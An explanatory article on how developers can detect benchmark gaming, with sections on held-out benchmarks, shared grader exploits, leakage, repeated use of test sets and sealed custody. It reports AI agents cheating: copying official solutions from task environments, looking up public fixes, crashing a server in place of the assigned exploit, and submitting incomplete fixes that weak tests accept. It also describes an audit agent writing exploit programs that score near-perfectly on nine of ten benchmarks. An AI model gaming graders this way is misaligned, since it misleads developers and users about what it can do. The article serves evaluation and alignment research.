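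NIST recommends using AI reviewers to search transcripts of agents' actions, with people checking what they flag. Its reviewers flagged too much at first, so the team narrowed the rules. They became more reliable when they had the intended solution for comparison. NIST found that agents had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of all its SWE-bench Verified logs and at least 4.8% of those from an internal cybersecurity benchmark, where they crashed a server instead of exploiting the assigned flaw. Rates this low couldn't explain a 30-point gain, but the true rates may be higher. A clean transcript also doesn't rule out contamination, because a model can recall an answer without taking any suspicious action.

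**Close the loophole and rescore A.** Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, measure the inflation as

G = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

A suspicious action isn't enough to show that a score is inflated, since an agent may read a hidden file that has no effect on its answer. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, reports an example second-hand. Cursor, which makes coding tools, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro. After Cursor sealed the project histories and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model had looked up fixes for about 55% of all tasks but lost only 14 points, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix.

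Restrictions can also remove legitimate help. NIST found that agents mostly used the internet to install software packages, so some of the drop in score after cutting off internet access may be unrelated to cheating. Running the starting model under the same restrictions helps show how much.

To check whether an unfamiliar format caused the fall, a developer can fine-tune throwaway copies of the starting and trained models on practice questions that share B's format but aren't in B. Suppose this moves the starting model from 50% to 54% on B and the trained model from 40% to 73%. The trained model now leads by 19 points, close to the 20 predicted from its gain on A, so it probably needed only practice with the format. If both copies instead finish at 54%, the practice has reversed the fall, but there is still no sign that the gain on A carried over to B.

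**A third benchmark** can help show whether the drop is specific to B. It should have a different format and grader from B, and the developer should choose it before seeing any model's score on it. If its score rises with A's, the drop was probably specific to B. If its score falls as B's did, a fault peculiar to B is less likely, though forgetting could lower both scores. The earlier checks are still necessary because wrongly formatted answers can lower a third score too, as may have happened to OpenHands LM on the Django tasks.

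### Testing whether a score depends on form or content

When an AI judge does the scoring, a developer can change the form of an answer and its content separately to see which one moves the score. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, do this with automatic rewrites. Some rewrites turn paragraphs into bullet points or remove headings while keeping the meaning. Others paraphrase the text or extract its main information while keeping the layout. The test then calculates

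G = Δform / (Δform + Δcontent + ε)

Here each Δ is the average drop in the judge's score after that kind of rewrite, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high G means that the score depends mostly on form. (This G is unrelated to Shao and colleagues' measure of inflation.)

In one comparison, the judge gave two summaries almost the same score, 8.2 and 8.1 out of 10, but human readers gave them 5.1 and 7.9. For the summary readers preferred, Δform was 0.08 and Δcontent was 0.15, so G was about 0.35. For the other, Δform was 0.31 and Δcontent was −0.12, meaning that rewriting its content raised the score slightly. The formula then gives a G of about 1.6, outside the paper's stated range of 0 to 1. When either drop is negative, it is safer to look at the two separately.

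Akter and colleagues checked their full detection system, which combines this test with other signals, against human judgments of 1,200 responses. About 74% of the cases it flagged were real gaming, and it caught about 79% of the gamed responses. It wrongly flagged 6.2% of legitimate responses, but 18.3% when the format rewrites failed automatic checks for preserved meaning. The content rewrites are also mild, since a good paraphrase should keep the quality of the original. Removing a key fact or inserting an error would test more directly whether the judge's scores depend on substance.

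The same rewrites can help explain a fall in B's score. If the score recovers when the developer restores the layout the model used before training, the judge was reacting to the layout, and the content may be as good as before. If the score stays low in both layouts, the developer has to look for the cause in the content.

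## Why gaming can leave the second score intact

A gamed model can also pass the test. Suppose the coding model's score rises from 50% to 80% on A and from 50% to 70% on B, which matches the pattern in earlier runs without gaming, but its capability hasn't changed. Something else must have added the 20 points on B. The two benchmarks may share a weakness, B's questions may have leaked into the training data, or the developer may have used B's scores to make decisions.

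### Shared exploits

Agent benchmarks are especially vulnerable to gaming because the grading software often runs in the same computer environment as the agent. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, UC Berkeley, 2026) audited ten popular agent benchmarks. An AI agent studied each benchmark's code and wrote a program to raise the score without doing the tasks. These programs got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten.

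Two flaws were especially common. Some benchmarks didn't properly separate the agent from the grader, and some graders trusted results that the agent could alter. On six of the ten benchmarks, at least one of these flaws caused the high scores.

A developer who wants a second benchmark for the same capability is particularly likely to choose one with the same flaw. Five of the ten benchmarks test coding or work in a terminal. By Wang and colleagues' classification, eight of the ten possible pairs of these five share a major flaw.

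Two benchmarks can share a kind of flaw without being vulnerable to the same exploit. The Berkeley team built a separate exploit for each benchmark, using an agent dedicated to finding them. The audit therefore shows that a system can score high without the capability being tested, but not how often ordinary training produces such scores.

After a coding agent patched the benchmarks, the original exploits almost stopped working, but a new audit found other ways to exploit the benchmarks. Only four of the patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Resisting one exploit therefore doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will resist others. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes the team's earlier audit of eight benchmarks, in which the exploit scored 73% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. In the later audit, it scored over 90%.

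Cursor measured how much a shared weakness raised scores on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. Both use software bugs that people have already fixed in public, so an agent can sometimes look up the fix. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* gives the first-hand account of the SWE-bench Pro experiment that Hyrax reported, and adds the Multilingual results. The table shows how far each score fell after Cursor restricted access to the project histories and the internet.

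| Model | Fall on SWE-bench Pro | Fall on SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | under 1 point | under 1 point |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 14.1 points | 9.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 20.7 points | 7.5 points |

Suppose a developer had used Pro as the training benchmark and Multilingual as the held-out one, and expected equal gains on both. Because 9 of Opus 4.8's 14 inflated points appeared on both benchmarks, the comparison would have revealed only the other 5, a gap that is easy to dismiss as noise.

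Multilingual alone would also have been misleading. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, both at maximum effort, the ordinary score rose by 14.8 points, but the score under restricted access rose by only 6.0. Cursor sells coding agents, so it has an interest in how people rank them, but its own model had the largest fall on Pro. Some of each fall may also come from losing legitimate help from the internet.

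The same weakness appeared in a training run at Poolside, which develops coding models. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reports that a model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose by about 20 points over one weekend, to about 64%. That would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models. The team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks had not risen similarly. They then found that the agent could copy the official solutions from material left in the tasks' environments.

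The comparison worked here but could easily have failed. Adams and colleagues found the same weakness in several related benchmarks, including, to a lesser extent, SWE-bench Multilingual. If the team had checked only one of those and the model had copied solutions there too, both scores would have risen.

After the first loophole was closed, the team read more of the model's work and found it still looking for solutions elsewhere, even on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks don't come directly from public projects. Some of these cases were hard to judge, because an agent that finds a published solution to a similar problem may be cheating or may be doing what a good engineer would do. Telling the model not to copy solutions reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

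An exploit can work on both benchmarks without copying or tampering. If a grader accepts incomplete fixes, a model can learn to stop as soon as its work would pass. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found tests that accepted a wrong solution in 28.5% of 49 sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks and in 25% of 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of environments for training coding models. A model that learned to submit incomplete fixes in R2E-Gym could therefore also earn points for them on SWE-bench Verified.

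The samples are small, so five weak tasks out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 50%. Rajan also compared 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified and found that models scored 14 points higher on the weakly tested tasks than on well-tested ones that people had rated equally difficult. Wrong solutions that passed the weak tests probably account for some of that difference. But the weakly tested tasks may also be easier in ways the ratings missed, and the comparison doesn't show that any model learned the habit in training.

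### Leakage into the second benchmark

Even with a sound grader, the second benchmark can fail to detect gaming if its questions reach the training data. This becomes more likely as a public benchmark ages, because people post solutions and discuss individual questions online. In February 2026, about 18 months after releasing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI described it as "increasingly contaminated".

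Training material can also resemble B without containing its exact questions. Suppose a developer asks a language model that has trained on B to write practice problems for A. Some of the problems may be close copies of B's with different names and numbers. This can happen even though the developer never opened B, and a search for matching text would not find the copies.

A fairly small leak can hide a large gap. Suppose the coding model's capability stays at 50%, so its score on B should stay there too, while a real gain in capability would have raised that score to 70%. If B has 500 questions and the model has memorized the answers to 75 of them, it gets those right and half of the other 425. Its score is then 57.5%, and the divergence shrinks from 20 points to 12.5. That is about the smallest gap that the simplest design with 500 questions on each benchmark can reliably detect. With 200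 memorized answers, the score on B reaches 70% and the gap disappears.

A leak hides gaming mostly when it enters during the training under test. If the starting checkpoint had already memorized those 200 answers, B would start at 70% and stay there while A rose, so the flat score would still be visible. A developer should therefore search the new training data for B's questions, including paraphrases, even after checking the data behind the starting model.

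### How repeated use turns B into a training benchmark

B's score can stop being independent evidence about a model even if no question leaks. If a developer changes the training recipe because B's score fell, and keeps the change because the score recovered, the developer has used B to choose the model. The adaptive overfitting that affects A can then affect B too.

An extreme case shows how much information exact scores contain. Suppose B has 1,000 yes/no questions, and someone submits 400 answer sheets, guessing at random on every question. By luck, some sheets score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. The person reverses all the answers on the sheets that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of the 400 sheets on each question. The combined sheet would score about 69% on B, but 50% on new questions.

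In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy called the reusable holdout. A developer submits a result to software that can check it on both the training data and the holdout. If the two figures differ by less than a slightly randomized tolerance, the software returns only the training figure, so the developer learns that the result held up but almost nothing else about the holdout. Otherwise, the software returns the holdout figure with random noise added. After a fixed number of such disagreements, the holdout has to be replaced.

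Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder in the same year for public leaderboards. It announces a new, rounded score only if a submission beats the previous best by at least a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Suppose the best score so far is 50% and the margin is 5 points. Fewer than one random sheet in a thousand would reach 55%, so nearly every sheet would get the same reply, and the person in the example could not tell which ones to reverse. The Ladder keeps the best score accurate, but other entrants learn little about how their own models did.

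Both methods were designed for two samples of the same kind of data. A developer would have to convert A's gain into an expected score on B before using the reusable holdout with two different benchmarks. The software could then report that the score on B was within the expected range, or return that score with noise added if it wasn't.

In practice, reuse has often done less damage than the theory allows. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years, by repeating the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but gains on the old images came with even larger gains on the new ones. Overfitting should have made part of each gain disappear on new images, so Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images.

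In the same year, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests. Entrants could see their scores on one part of the test data during a competition, while a hidden part decided the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two sets of scores and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

These results are reassuring about luck and memorization, but less so about exploits that work on both benchmarks. In both studies, the second dataset came from the same source or procedure as the first, so a trick that worked on one would probably have worked on the other. The entrants were also people who made a limited number of submissions, mostly with ordinary image or data models. An AI agent can try far more changes and look for flaws in the grader as it works.

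### Private benchmarks over many rounds

Keeping a benchmark private doesn't remove this problem, because a developer can still learn what sort of questions to expect. A session description for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference argues that contamination becomes "impossible by design" if benchmarks are never public and always changing. That may be true of contamination by copied questions.

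Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), model this as a repeated game. In each round, a developer submits a model, and an evaluator tests it on k tasks drawn at random from a private set. The developer then sees those tasks and adjusts the next model. The tasks are new each time, but they come from the same mixture, which leaves out some skills that matter in real use. As the developer learns the mixture, it benefits from concentrating on the tested skills and neglecting the rest.

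Truong and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting loss of real-world performance. After t rounds, the limit is proportional to

kt / (kt + N)

where N is the number of possible tasks. With 400 possible tasks and four drawn per round, the limit after ten rounds is 9% of its maximum. With 32 drawn per round, it is 44%. Drawing fewer tasks slows the leak, but it also makes the scores noisier. The standard error with four tasks is nearly three times as large as with 32.

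The remedy is to change the mixture of tasks as well as the questions. In a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the loss kept growing over 200 rounds when the mixture stayed the same. When the evaluator regularly found neglected skills and added tasks for them, the loss peaked and then declined. The simulation assumes that a model has a fixed capacity, so that improving one skill must weaken another, an assumption that only partly holds in real training. Even without that assumption, new questions of the same kind protect against memorization but don't stop a developer from specializing in that kind of question.

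The reusable holdout and the Ladder don't solve this problem either. Truong and colleagues note that these methods prevent overfitting to a fixed dataset, whereas in their own model the developer learns the evaluator's mixture of tasks.

### Rejecting a model and training it to pass

Rejecting a model because of a low score on B can be very different from training on B, even if both leak information about B. A thought experiment from 2025 shows why. It concerns alignment, which means that an AI system's goals match what its developers intended.

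Suppose 90% of a team's training ideas produce a misaligned system. The team also has a test that passes 90% of aligned systems and fails 90% of misaligned ones. But a small change would let any misaligned system pass while leaving it misaligned.

If the team trains each system to pass, the training will probably produce that small change. Every system then passes, and the chance that one is aligned is still about 10%. The team could instead leave the test out of training, discard any system that fails and start again with another idea. Out of 100 ideas, 10 would produce aligned systems, and 9 of those would pass. The other 90 would produce misaligned systems, and 9 of those would also pass. A system that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

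The argument also applies to benchmark gaming. In the earlier example with 1,000 training runs, discarding every run in which the score on B collapses lowers the share of gamed runs from 20% to 10%. If the developer instead trains on B's tasks until the score recovers, the share of gamed runs may stay at 20%, and the developer can no longer use B to identify them.

One objection is that the ideas aren't independent. The same people usually come up with them, so if several fail, the rest are probably worse than the team had thought. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the problem is equally likely to be easy, in which case 19% of ideas work, or hard, in which case 1% do. On average 10% of ideas work, and a system that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if ten systems have failed and the eleventh passes, its chance is only about 25%, because ten failures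 make it more likely that the problem is hard.

Retraining also costs money. Only 18 of the 100 systems pass, so the team needs an average of five to six full training runs to get one that passes. A company that can afford only one large run can't follow a rule that requires starting again after a failure. It may also be tempted to adjust the failed system until it passes, which would make the test part of training again.

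Training on the test can sometimes even be the better choice. Bayes' rule gives

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (pass rate if aligned / pass rate if misaligned)

In the original example, the odds of a system being aligned before the test are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 9, so a system that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Suppose instead that training on the test makes 60% of systems aligned but lets every system pass. The ratio is then 1, so the test can't distinguish aligned systems from misaligned ones, but a system that passes has a 60% chance of being aligned. Similarly, adding B's tasks to the training might give a developer a better coding model, but the developer would need another benchmark to find out.

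Most real development falls somewhere between the two methods. After a failure, a team usually looks at what went wrong and changes the recipe rather than picking its next idea at random, so it learns a little about the test each time. Keeping a measure out of training also doesn't guarantee that it stays reliable. Researchers found in 2026 that training on one measure of alignment sometimes weakened another that they had held out.

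### Keeping the second benchmark held out

The safest way to use B is to look at it rarely and to learn little from each look. This matters separately from the false alarms that repeated looks cause, because here the danger is that the developer's choices adapt to B. Suppose the developer receives only a yes or no on whether B is within the expected range. After m such verdicts, there are at most 2ᵐ different models the developer could have ended up with. Using the earlier formula for the best of n candidates, luck can inflate the final model's score on B by at most

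√(2 log 2ᵐ) standard errors

on average. With 500 questions and a standard error of 2.24 points, the limit is 4.6 points after three verdicts and 8.3 after ten. Exact scores allow far more possible choices and so give a much weaker guarantee. The limit covers only luck on B's particular questions, though, and even a few verdicts could steer a developer toward B's format.

A bare verdict doesn't explain a failure, so the developer will want to read the model's answers, and anyone who reads them learns what B's questions are like. It helps to divide B into two parts before training starts. The developer can use one part to investigate a failure, then stop using its questions as a test, and keep the other part hidden for later checks.

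Someone outside the development team should hold the sealed questions. This custodian runs the tests, returns only the agreed verdict and records every request, so that readers can later see how often B has influenced a decision. The custodian also has to keep the questions away from the model and any agents that help develop it, which proved difficult in the recitation study. An outside evaluator who tests a model through its developer's servers has a similar problem, because the test sends the questions to the developer. The two sides then need to agree on who can read the logs and how soon the developer must delete them.

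Even with good custody, the questions need replacing from time to time. New ones may be harder or easier, so the custodian should keep the starting checkpoint and run it on both sets. If it scores 50% on the old questions and 44% on the new, a later model's score on the new set should be compared with 44%. Some replacements should also test parts of the capability that the old questions neglected, for the reason Truong and colleagues give. User complaints are a good place to find those parts, because they describe failures that the existing benchmarks didn't predict.

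Finally, the developer can keep one more benchmark sealed until they have chosen the model to release. The custodian then opens it once and reports the score, whatever it is. If B has gradually become a training benchmark, the model may do well on A and B but poorly on this one. A developer who then changes the model has used the final benchmark to guide development, and will need a new one to test the result.
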